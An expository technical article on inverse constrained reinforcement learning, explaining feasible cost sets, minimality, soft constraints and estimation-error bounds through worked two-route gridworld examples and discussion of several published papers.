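# Feasible constraint sets in inverse constrained reinforcement learning and their use for safe transfer

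## Constrained decision problems and learning constraints from an expert

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the problem of inferring which constraints an agent obeys from its behavior. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. The reward alone often omits rules that its designer takes for granted. For example, a car rewarded only for a short journey has no reason to stop at a red light. The designer could write down the missing rules, but many are hard to state exactly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of the distance between cars merging on a highway, where the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. ICRL instead infers the rules from the choices of an expert who already behaves safely.

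Inferring a constraint from an expert's behaviour rarely gives a single answer, because many different constraints can explain the same behaviour. This ambiguity matters most when a learner applies the inferred constraint in a new environment, where constraints that all explain the expert's behaviour may rule out different actions as unsafe.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The initial state follows a distribution $\mu_0$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma \in [0,1)$ is the discount factor. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

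A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds two things. The cost function $c(s,a)$ attaches a non-negative cost to every state-action pair and is the mathematical form of the constraint. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest expected discounted cost that a policy may incur. The forward problem is to earn as much reward as the budget allows:

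$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

A budget of zero makes the constraint hard. Costs are never negative, so later steps cannot offset an earlier cost, and the agent may never visit a state-action pair with a positive cost. The size of a positive cost therefore makes no difference, and the constraint amounts to a list of forbidden pairs.

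A positive budget makes the constraint soft. The agent may risk a state-action pair whose cost far exceeds the budget if the chance of reaching it is small enough. For example, with a budget of 1, a 5% chance of an immediate cost of 10 is acceptable because the expected cost is 0.5. Anwar and colleagues restrict their method to hard constraints, reasoning that safety rules and physical limits often take that form.

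A constraint can apply to states or to actions. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a generic car model that permits speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A 100 km/h speed limit on a particular road removes states, while a particular engine that can't exceed 4 m/s² removes actions. Both kinds of constraint can be expressed with $c(s,a)$, because a state constraint assigns a cost to every action available in the constrained state.

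### Values, advantages and occupancy measures

Comparing individual choices requires a measure of what follows from each of them. The reward action-value function is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The reward value function averages it over the actions that the policy would choose:

$$Q^{r,\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big], \qquad V^{r,\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{r,\pi}(s,a).$$

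Putting $c$ in place of $r$ gives the corresponding functions for cost, $Q^{c,\pi}$ and $V^{c,\pi}$, which measure the cost still to come. The reward advantage is the difference

$$A^{r,\pi}(s,a)=Q^{r,\pi}(s,a)-V^{r,\pi}(s).$$

In ICRL, the policy in this formula is the expert's, $\pi^E$. The advantage of an action is then the extra reward from taking it in a given state and following the expert's policy afterward, compared with following the expert's policy throughout.

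The occupancy measure describes a whole policy at once. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

Liu and colleagues multiply $\rho^\pi$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to one. Without that factor, the policy's expected reward is $\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and its expected cost is $\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $\rho^\pi$, so for a finite problem the forward problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Testing one policy against many candidate cost functions also takes little computation, because $\rho^\pi$ stays fixed and each candidate needs only a new weighted sum.

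### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent can travel from a start cell to a goal by two routes. The short one goes through a cell $x$ and takes two steps, and the long one avoids $x$ and takes three. Every move succeeds. The last step, into the goal, gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one $0.9^2=0.81$. The expert takes the long route. If it were placed in $x$, it would continue to the goal.

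At the start, $Q^{r,\pi^E}$ is 0.9 for the short action and $V^{r,\pi^E}$ is 0.81, so the short action has a reward advantage of 0.09. An agent maximizing only reward would take it. If the expert is optimal, a constraint must forbid that action.

One explanation assigns a cost of 1 to the short action, the step into $x$. Another assigns a cost of 1 to being in $x$, whatever the agent does there. Under a hard constraint, either cost rules out the short route and leaves the long one as the best available.

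| Route from the start | Steps | Discounted reward | Cost if the action is costly | Cost if cell $x$ is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through $x$ | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Long | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The two costs differ slightly on the short route because the agent enters $x$ one step after the start, but any positive cost exceeds a budget of zero, so both rule the route out. The expert's behaviour in $x$ does not distinguish them either. An agent in $x$ should continue to the goal if the danger is in the plank, because it has already crossed it. It should do the same if the danger is in the gas, because it must leave at once and the way out is also the way to the goal.

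The example works only if the constraint is hard. If the short action had a cost of 1 and the budget were 0.5, the best policy would take the short route half the time and earn 0.855 on average, so an expert who never took it would be giving up reward unnecessarily.

### The inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy given a cost function. The inverse problem is to find a cost function under which the expert's policy solves the forward problem, given that policy, the transition probabilities, the reward and the budget. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a cost function feasible, and the feasible cost set contains all such functions. Some definitions of the set also require minimality, meaning that the constraint must forbid no more than is needed to explain the expert's policy. In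 practice, a learner seldom knows the transition probabilities or the expert's policy exactly and has to estimate both from samples.

ICRL usually assumes that the learner knows the reward. Anwar and colleagues defend this by splitting a task into "do this" and "do not do that". They argue that the first part is often easy to write down and that the second is the difficult one. Liu and colleagues add that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so the problem would be even harder if both were unknown. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the learner can infer constraints that don't exist. For example, if the expert took the long route because it enjoyed the view, a learner whose reward ignored the view would wrongly infer that the shorter route was forbidden.

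The learner can infer constraints from an expert's detour because it knows the reward. Yue and colleagues reason that if the expert declines an action with a positive reward advantage, the action must violate the constraint, since otherwise the expert could have done better. This inference doesn't apply to an action that would have earned less. If the example also had a four-step route, worth $0.9^3=0.729$, the expert would ignore it whether or not it was dangerous, so the learner could infer nothing about its safety from its absence in the demonstrations.

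### From one inferred constraint to all of them

Researchers used this kind of reasoning before ICRL had settled methods. Scobee and Sastry describe a 2018 method in which Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay sampled trajectories that performed better than the demonstrated ones and inferred that a hidden constraint must block them. The constraint had to lie somewhere along the better trajectories and outside the demonstrated ones. Many possible constraints met these conditions, and the method had no principled way to rank them.

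Scobee and Sastry supplied a ranking by likelihood. They assumed an expert who usually, though not always, prefers trajectories with more reward, and who never enters the forbidden set $C$. With $R(\xi)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$, its probability is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how closely the expert pursues reward, and $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities of the permitted trajectories sum to one. Forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took reduces $Z(C)$ and makes the observed behaviour more probable. The best constraint therefore forbids the set of trajectories with the highest total probability under the unconstrained model, without forbidding any demonstrated trajectory.

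In the two-route example with $\beta=1$, the unconstrained model gives the short route a probability of 52% and the long route 48%, so ten demonstrations of the long route in a row have a probability of about 0.0006. Forbidding either the short action or cell $x$ raises that probability to 1. The likelihood is the same for both constraints because they remove exactly the same trajectory, and minimality does not distinguish them either, since each forbids a single thing.

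Unless the candidate constraints are limited, maximum likelihood also has the trivial solution of forbidding every state-action pair that the expert did not visit. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by adding one simple constraint at a time, always choosing the one that removed the most remaining probability, and stopping when another constraint barely improved the fit.

The researchers tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it recovered matched the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any agent would have made that move, because the goal was in the bottom-right corner. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it did not mark every square of it and wrongly marked three others.

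The method searches a finite list of candidate constraints and requires a model of the environment's dynamics. Anwar and colleagues removed both limits by training a neural network to predict whether each state-action pair is permitted, with a penalty for forbidding too many pairs. In one test, they learned a constraint for a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions that had to stay out of part of the space. They then applied this constraint to two other agents, a simple point robot with a different reward and the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert performance. Agents trained with two comparison methods also violated no constraints, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without a constraint. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to learned constraints that forbade too many state-action pairs.

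These methods all return one constraint. The idea of describing every acceptable answer instead came from inverse reinforcement learning, an older problem in which the reward is unknown. The ambiguity there is extreme, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any expert. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, classify the responses to this ambiguity. Many methods use a rule of thumb to select one reward. Others require more information, such as demonstrations in several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use several environments and reduce the effort involved by choosing those in which an expert's demonstrations would be most useful.

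Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) stated the conditions that a reward must meet to make the expert optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the whole set of rewards that meet these conditions and treated an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a rule for picking one of them. This let them analyze how errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy distort the set, regardless of the rule used. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to cost functions.

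Lazzati and colleagues object that the feasible reward set contains a continuum of rewards, so no practical algorithm can compute it explicitly, and that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the number of states. The first difficulty also applies to costs, because the short action in the two-route example can have any positive cost. But a learner can keep the conditions that define the set instead of listing its members, and use them to test a candidate cost or to search for the member that a proposed plan would violate most.

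That trouble is worth taking because the environment may change. Suppose that in the source environment, where the learner observed the expert, a second action at the start only bumped into a wall. In the target environment, where the learner must act, the wall is gone and the same action leads into $x$. This new route is worth 0.9, like the old short route. A learner that had concluded the rotten plank was the danger would take the new route, because this step does not cross the plank. If the real danger was gas in $x$, the learner would walk into it, even though its inferred constraint had explained every choice the expert made.

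A learner that had kept both explanations would find that they assign different costs to the new passage but zero cost to the long route. Taking the long route is a robust plan with respect to these two costs because it stays within budget whichever is true. If the passage was in fact safe, the learner has given up 0.09 of reward.

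## Which cost functions are consistent with the expert

Testing directly whether each cost function is feasible would require solving a forward problem for every one. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues instead give conditions that a learner can check one state-action pair at a time. These conditions are easiest to follow if the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's policy exactly.

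### Conditions on single actions

The conditions compare $Q^c$ and $V^c$, the cost value functions of the expert's policy. The comparison that applies depends on whether the expert takes the action and on the action's reward advantage $A^r(s,a)$.

| Does the expert take the action? | Reward advantage | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$ |
| No | Positive | $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$ |
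| No | Zero or negative | $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$ |

Under a hard constraint, these conditions become simpler. A safe expert never incurs a cost, so $V^c$ is zero in every state and $Q^c(s,a)$ equals the immediate cost $c(s,a)$. Every action the expert takes must therefore have zero cost. The cost of an untaken action must be positive if the action has a positive reward advantage, and zero otherwise.

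Optimality alone doesn't require that last condition. If an action earns no more than the expert's choice, the expert's policy stays optimal however much the action costs. Yue and colleagues set its cost to zero for minimality.

For hard constraints, the conditions are also sufficient. The difference in expected reward between any policy $\pi$ and the expert's policy is

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,A^r(s,a),$$

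where $\rho^\pi$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. A policy that obeys the constraint uses only actions whose reward advantage is zero or negative. The sum can't be positive, so no safe policy beats the expert.

In the two-route example, the short action has a reward advantage of 0.09 and the long route, which the expert takes, has an advantage of 0. The four-step route adds a third option with an advantage of $0.729-0.81=-0.081$. The conditions require a positive cost for the short action and zero cost for everything else. The minimal feasible cost set therefore contains one function for each positive cost of the short action, up to the maximum the learner allows.

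If two routes earn the same reward and the expert always takes one of them, the other has a reward advantage of zero. In their 2024 preprint, Yue and colleagues wrote that such a route must violate a constraint if it doesn't overlap with the expert's, although their formal conditions gave it no cost. In a summary of the published version, they say that routes with the same or lower reward "may or may not" violate the constraint. The later statement is correct for an expert who is merely optimal, because such an expert can break ties in any way. If the expert instead chooses at random between the two routes, it would take a given route ten times in a row with a probability of about 0.001, so seeing this is some evidence that the other route violates a constraint. The likelihood method of Scobee and Sastry assumes an expert who chooses at random in this way, and can infer constraints from such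 a pattern.

### From the conditions to a formula

Yue and colleagues also write the whole set as one formula. Its derivation starts from the definition of $Q^c$, which is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost still to come:

$$Q^c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

Solving for $c(s,a)$, and then adding and subtracting $V^c(s)$, gives

$$c(s,a)=\big[Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)\big]+V^c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

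This equation holds for every cost function. The bracket is the cost advantage, which measures how much more cost an action brings than the expert's choice. The conditions restrict only its sign. It must be positive where an untaken action has a positive reward advantage, zero for the expert's own actions, and zero or negative elsewhere. The cost advantage thus follows the sign of the reward advantage, and apart from ties it equals $A^r(s,a)$ times some non-negative number $\zeta(s,a)$. The result is

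$$c=A^r\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V^c.$$

Here $E$ assigns the value of a state to each of its actions, and $P$ averages the value of the next state over the transition probabilities.

The term $A^r\zeta$ assigns a cost to actions that would earn more reward than the expert's choice. The multiplier $\zeta$ can differ between actions, so the expert's behavior shows that a higher-reward action is costly but not how costly it is.

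The term $(E-\gamma P)V^c$ moves costs between the steps of a trajectory. It adds $V^c(s_0)-\gamma V^c(s_1)$ at the first step, $\gamma V^c(s_1)-\gamma^2V^c(s_2)$ at the second, and so on. Everything cancels except $V^c(s_0)$, so every policy that starts in the same state incurs the same extra cost, and the term cannot change which policy has the lower total cost.

Metelli and colleagues earlier derived a formula of the same form for rewards. In their version the reward is unknown, so the actions the expert doesn't take can't be distinguished from each other, and each can have any penalty, including zero. In the cost version, the known reward determines which of these actions must have a penalty.

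The conditions require $\zeta>0$ wherever the reward advantage is positive. Where it is negative, $\zeta$ must be zero under a hard constraint and can be zero or positive under a soft one. The proof in the 2024 preprint instead requires $\zeta$ to be positive for every pair. Under a hard constraint, this would give the four-step route a cost of $-0.081\,\zeta$, and costs can't be negative. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Yue and colleagues, restates the formula with $\zeta$ zero or positive. This allows $\zeta=0$ for the short action, which would then have zero cost, leaving the expert's detour unexplained.

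The formula and the conditions differ slightly when an action the expert does not take has zero reward advantage. The formula gives that action the same expected future cost as the expert's choice, while the conditions also allow a lower one. This difference matters only for soft constraints, because under a hard constraint the expert's expected future cost is already zero, and costs cannot be negative.

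### A costly action or a costly cell

Both explanations of the expert's detour, a rotten plank on the short action and gas in cell $x$, fit the general formula. The expert's future cost at the start is zero, so the formula gives the short action a cost of $0.09\,\zeta-0.9\,V^c(x)$. From $x$ the expert steps to the goal at a cost of $V^c(x)$.

| Explanation | $V^c(x)$ | $\zeta$ for the short action | Cost of the short action | Cost of continuing from $x$ |
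|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten plank | 0 | 11.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gas in $x$ | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The gas and the mixture both give the short route a total discounted cost of 0.9. The second term of the formula only moves part or all of that cost from the step into $x$ to the step out of it. An observer who sees only behavior that begins at the start cell cannot tell where along the short route the cost falls.

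For hard constraints, however, Yue and colleagues set $V^c$ to zero in every state. The formula reduces to $c=A^r\zeta$, which includes the rotten plank but excludes the gas. At $x$, the expert would continue, so continuing has zero reward advantage and must also have zero cost. The learner therefore treats the action as dangerous and the cell as safe, although no observation supports that choice.

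This restriction goes beyond the definition of feasibility, which requires only that the expert's policy be optimal from the initial state. The policy meets that requirement with gas in $x$, because the expert never goes there. The short formula also requires the policy to incur no cost when started from any other state, including those the expert avoids.

Yue and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They leave out states where every action breaks the constraint, noting that the expert has no policy there. If the cell contains gas, $x$ is such a state. But the learner would have to know about the gas before it could leave $x$ out. Without $x$, it also couldn't judge the short action, whose reward advantage depends on what the expert would earn from $x$ onward.

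Scobee and Sastry treat such states differently. They call a state empty if the constraint forbids every action in it. Where transitions are certain, they also forbid every action that leads to an empty state, and repeat this step until nothing changes. With gas in $x$, the rule first makes $x$ empty and then forbids the short action. The resulting ban covers everything the rotten plank would forbid, plus the step out of $x$. The rule keeps the two explanations separate and shows why they have the same effect on an agent at the start.

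Scobee and Sastry note that when transitions are random, the meaning of an empty state depends on the system. Any action that might eventually lead to $x$ has a positive expected cost, which exceeds a budget of exactly zero, so a single dangerous cell can rule out actions many steps away.

### What minimality removes

Without minimality, the feasible cost set is much larger. Under a hard constraint, and again assuming the expert is safe in every state, the cost must be zero for the expert's actions and positive for untaken actions with a positive reward advantage, but can be any nonnegative value for all other actions. The set therefore includes costs that forbid every action the expert did not take.

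The number of possible constraint sets grows quickly with the number of state-action pairs. A seven-by-seven grid with eight actions in each cell has 392 pairs, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given cell uses 49 of them. If 300 of the unused pairs have no reward advantage, each can be either forbidden or allowed, so $2^{300}$ lists of forbidden pairs explain the expert equally well.

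Every cost function in the minimal set forbids exactly the state-action pairs with a positive reward advantage, and the functions differ only in how large the costs are. Size doesn't matter under a budget of zero, so these infinitely many cost functions amount to a single constraint. A plan that satisfies one of them in a new environment satisfies all of them, provided that the budget there is also zero. Keeping the whole set adds caution about hard constraints only if the learner drops minimality or allows costs on cells such as $x$.

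Minimality is easy to apply here because the learner has the expert's exact policy, so it can compute the reward advantages once and get the list from their signs. It is harder to apply with only a sample of trajectories. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely, and notes that searching all combinations is intractable. Greedy methods approximate that set, as in Scobee and Sastry's search, which adds one constraint at a time.

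The two papers by Yue and colleagues handle minimality differently. *Provably Efficient Exploration* includes it in the definition of the feasible cost set. *Understanding Constraint Inference* leaves it out of the definition, but its conditions still require that actions the expert didn't take, if they have no reward advantage, not have a higher cost than the expert's choice. That requirement comes from minimality, so the set as defined is larger than the set the conditions describe. The same paper points out that blocking every departure from the expert's trajectories is a trivial way to stay safe in a new environment, but sacrifices reward.

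The meaning of "minimal" also depends on which pairs are counted. The general definition in *Provably Efficient Exploration* counts the pairs with a positive cost advantage. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues instead count the pairs with a positive cost. The two counts agree only if the expert's future cost is zero everywhere.

Suppose that cell $x$ had three entrances, each with a positive reward advantage, and one exit. Three rotten planks would explain the expert's behavior with three costly pairs, while gas in the cell would explain it with only one, the exit. The gas is then the simpler explanation if we count costly pairs. If we count positive cost advantages, the two explanations tie, because all three entrances lead to a cost in both cases. If the learner first applies the rule of Scobee and Sastry, the planks are simpler, because three pairs are forbidden with the planks and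 four with the gas. The preference for simple constraints therefore doesn't settle whether the danger lies in the actions or in the cell.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that ICRL methods generally assume a known reward and look for the minimum constraint set to make the constraint identifiable. These assumptions remove much of the ambiguity, but they do not determine where the danger lies along a route the expert avoids unless the learner also decides in advance whether constraints apply to states or to actions.

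### Constraints that never bind

The minimal feasible set misses real constraints that the expert would have obeyed anyway, because they don't change the expert's behavior. For example, it assigns no cost to the slow four-step route, even if that route crosses a minefield.

Yue and colleagues' experiments contain constraints of this kind. They built four seven-by-seven grids, each with its own arrangement of constrained cells. The agent started in the lower left corner and could move in eight directions. It received a reward of 1 at a target cell, located in the upper right corner in Gridworlds 1, 2 and 4 and in the upper left in Gridworld 3. Entering a constrained cell incurred a cost of 1. The expert had trained with the true constraints, and the learner had to infer them.

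The researchers compared the inferred cost with the true one using a weighted measure of overlap with a maximum of 1. The measure first rescales both cost functions so that every positive value is at least 1. A pair with a positive cost under both functions then counts as a full match, even if the two costs differ in size. Only pairs that are costly under just one function lower the score, so a score below 1 indicates missing or surplus constraints.

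In Gridworlds 2 and 4 the score leveled off below 1 because the learner recovered only part of the true constraint. Yue and colleagues explain that entering the constrained cells it missed would not have brought the agent more reward. The rewards and costs of the learned policies still gradually approached the expert's, so a test of performance in the source environment would not have revealed that the learned constraint was incomplete.

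More training can't fix this, because the minimal set assigns no cost to the missing cells even when the learner knows the environment and the expert's policy perfectly. Dropping minimality would allow a cost there, but it would also allow the same cost on harmless cells that the expert had no reason to visit. Only an expert with a reason to enter these cells, such as one with a different goal, could reveal which ones are costly.

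The hard-constraint formula applies only approximately to the grids. Each move had a 5% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. If a failed move could put the agent in a constrained cell, no policy would have had an expected cost of exactly zero.

One constraint can also make another impossible to infer from the expert's behavior. Suppose an obstacle is several cells thick. Forbidding the agent to enter the outer cells already explains why the expert walks around it, and no trajectory reaches the inner cells without crossing the outer ones. The expert therefore behaves the same way whether or not the inner cells are dangerous. This may be one reason Scobee and Sastry's method did not mark every square of the obstacle that their volunteers walked around.

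### Soft constraints

For a positive budget, Yue and colleagues assume a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in a given state. They show that if an action the expert doesn't take has a positive reward advantage, the expert must have used up its budget, meaning that its expected future cost at the start equals the budget. Otherwise it could take that action with a small probability and get more reward while staying within the budget. The action must also cost more than the expert's choice.

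Suppose the budget is 0.5, cell $x$ itself has zero cost, and the first step of the long route costs 0.5, so the expert uses the whole budget. The short action must now cost more than 0.5, whereas under a hard constraint any positive cost was enough.

The conditions apply only to a deterministic expert, but optimal policies under a positive budget often mix actions to use the budget fully. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.5, the best policy took each route half the time. Its expected cost at the start is 0.5, but the short route costs 1 and the long route costs 0. Neither equals 0.5, so both actions fail the condition for actions that the expert takes.

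Even for a deterministic expert, the conditions aren't sufficient for a cost function to be feasible. Suppose the short action costs 0.6, the four-step route is added at no cost, and the expert takes the long route, which uses its whole budget of 0.5. All the conditions hold, since the higher-reward short action costs more than 0.5 and the lower-reward four-step route costs less. But an agent that takes the short action with probability 5/6 and the four-step route otherwise also has an expected cost of 0.5, and its expected return is 0.8715, compared with the expert's 0.81. The expert is therefore not optimal, so this cost function isn't feasible.

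The conditions miss this because they examine one action at a time, while an agent can save cost in one place and spend it in another. The Lagrangian form of the forward problem, which Yue and colleagues use in *Understanding Constraint Inference*, supplies the missing link. It replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and lets the agent maximize $r-\lambda c$. If at least one policy stays strictly below the budget, the right price leads to the same best reward as the original problem. For an expert who spends the whole budget, the cost function is feasible if a single $\lambda\ge 0$ satisfies

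$$A^r(s,a)\le\lambda\big[Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s)\big]$$

for every state and action. No departure from the expert's policy is then worth its price.

In the example, the zero-cost four-step route requires $-0.081\le-0.5\,\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can be at most 0.162. The short action has a reward advantage of 0.09, so it must incur at least $0.09/0.162\approx0.56$ of extra cost. Its total cost must therefore be at least about 1.06, well above the 0.5 implied by the separate conditions. In the formula, $\zeta$ must be at least $1/\lambda$ for every action with a positive reward advantage and at most $1/\lambda$ for every action with a negative one. A learner that chooses each $\zeta$ independently can produce soft constraints that fail to explain the expert.

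### Imperfect experts and wrong rewards

Even occasional mistakes by the expert can make the exact feasible set empty. Suppose the expert takes the short route once in a hundred trips. Under a hard constraint, that route must have zero cost, because the expert takes it. But if it has zero cost, the expert should take it every time. No cost function makes this behavior optimal, so the feasible set is empty. The same happens if the expert sometimes takes a safe but slower route.

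A likelihood method can account for the wandering because it assigns some probability to slower trajectories. It still can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates, so a single careless trip across the plank would make the plank look permitted. Scobee and Sastry point out that a violation in the data can lead their method to infer a less restrictive constraint.

Some errors in the reward are harmless. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the sign of every reward advantage unchanged, and $\zeta$ absorbs the difference in scale. Adding an amount that depends only on the current state and subtracting its discounted value at the next state also leaves the advantages unchanged, because these terms cancel along a trajectory, as the second term of the cost formula does.

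Other errors change the list of forbidden actions. Suppose the expert who enjoys the view values it at 0.1 on the first step of the long route. The long route is then worth 0.91 to the expert and the short one 0.9, so the true reward advantage of the short action is $-0.01$. A learner that leaves the view out of the reward would calculate 0.09. The smaller an advantage is, the smaller the reward error needed to reverse its sign.

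*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the reward is known and allows for experts with different preferences. The method sorts demonstrations into groups, learns reward weights for each group and infers constraints that all the groups share. It marks a state as forbidden only if doing so makes every group's demonstrations more likely. This makes the method less likely to mistake one group's preference for a constraint, but it may miss a real constraint that only one group would have had reason to break.

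## Exploring the environment to estimate the feasible set

A learner can estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy by moving through the environment, recording where each action leads and asking what the expert would do in the states it reaches. Errors in these estimates change the reward advantages, which can wrongly add an action to the list of forbidden ones or remove it. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues calculate how far such errors distort the feasible cost set and propose two ways of exploring that reduce these errors. The formulas below come from their 2024 preprint.

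### From estimation errors to cost errors

The calculation starts from the formula for feasible cost functions, $c=A^r\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V^c$. Take any true feasible cost, keep its $\zeta$ and $V^c$, and replace the reward advantages and transition probabilities with the learner's estimates, which carry hats:

$$\hat c=\hat A^r\zeta+(E-\gamma\hat P)V^c.$$

The difference between the two costs is then at most

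$$|c-\hat c|\le\gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big|+\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big|\,\zeta .$$

The term with $V^c$ comes from mispredicting future costs. It disappears under a hard constraint, because a safe expert incurs no future costs. The other term multiplies the error in the reward advantage by $\zeta$, which can be large. In the two-route example, the rotten plank has a cost of 1 and the short action has a reward advantage of 0.09, so $\zeta$ is about 11.1. A learner that estimated the advantage as 0.10 would infer a cost of 1.11.

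A learner that estimated it as $-0.01$ would get a cost of $-0.11$, but costs can't be negative. Its estimated set would instead give the short action zero cost and permit it. The construction therefore works only when the estimated advantage has the right sign.

The error in the advantage has two sources, the transition probabilities and the expert's policy:

$$\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(\hat P-P)\hat V^r\big|+\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)PV^r\big| .$$

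With a discount factor of 0.9, the two fractions are 18 and 17.1. They are this large because a small mistake about one step can recur at every later step.

More samples reduce both errors. Let $N_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the learner has tried a state-action pair by iteration $k$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples can stray from its true mean, converts this count into an uncertainty about the cost:

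$$U_k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{2N_k(s,a)}},\;C_{\max}\Big\}.$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost the learner allows, and $\ell_k$ grows only with the logarithm of the sample count. Four times as many samples roughly halve the uncertainty. The constant $\sigma$ is

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\frac{(3+\gamma)R_{\max}}{A_{\min}}+(1-\gamma)\Big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero size of any reward advantage.

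In the two-route example, with a maximum reward and cost of 1, the bracket is $3.9/0.09+0.1\approx43.4$. The fraction in front of it is 90, so $\sigma$ is about 3,900. On a grid with 392 state-action pairs, the same constants and a 5% probability that the guarantee fails, the learner would have to try a pair about 400 million times before $U_k$ fell below $C_{\max}$. Until then, the learner gets no new information about that pair's cost from the formula.

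$A_{\min}$ matters because the learner has to determine whether each advantage is positive or negative. An action that earns 0.001 less than the expert's choice raises $\sigma$ as much as one that earns 0.001 more. The learner doesn't know $A_{\min}$ in advance either, so to compute $\sigma$ it would have to assume a lower bound on it.

### When an estimated set is good enough

The feasible cost set usually has infinitely many members, so the learner needs a way to compare whole sets. Yue and colleagues use a two-sided criterion modelled on earlier work on rewards. Let $\mathcal C$ be the true set, $\hat{\mathcal C}$ the estimated set and $\eta$ the target accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these must hold:

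$$\inf_{\hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\,\sup_{\pi^*}\big|Q^{c,\pi^*}(s,a)-Q^{\hat c,\pi^*}(s,a)\big|\le\eta\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal C,$$

$$\inf_{c\in\mathcal C}\,\sup_{\hat\pi^*}\big|Q^{c,\hat\pi^*}(s,a)-Q^{\hat c,\hat\pi^*}(s,a)\big|\le\eta\quad\text{for every }\hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is any policy that is optimal under $c$ in the true environment, and $\hat\pi^*$ is any policy that is optimal under $\hat c$ in the estimated one. The first line requires completeness, meaning that every true feasible cost has a close estimate, but a learner could achieve that by returning every conceivable cost function. The second line prevents this by requiring every estimate to be close to a true feasible cost. The second line would not be enough alone, because a learner could satisfy it by returning only one correct cost.

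The criterion compares total discounted costs. An error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1 when the discount factor is 0.9, so the learner has to estimate the cost of each step to within a tenth of the error allowed in the total.

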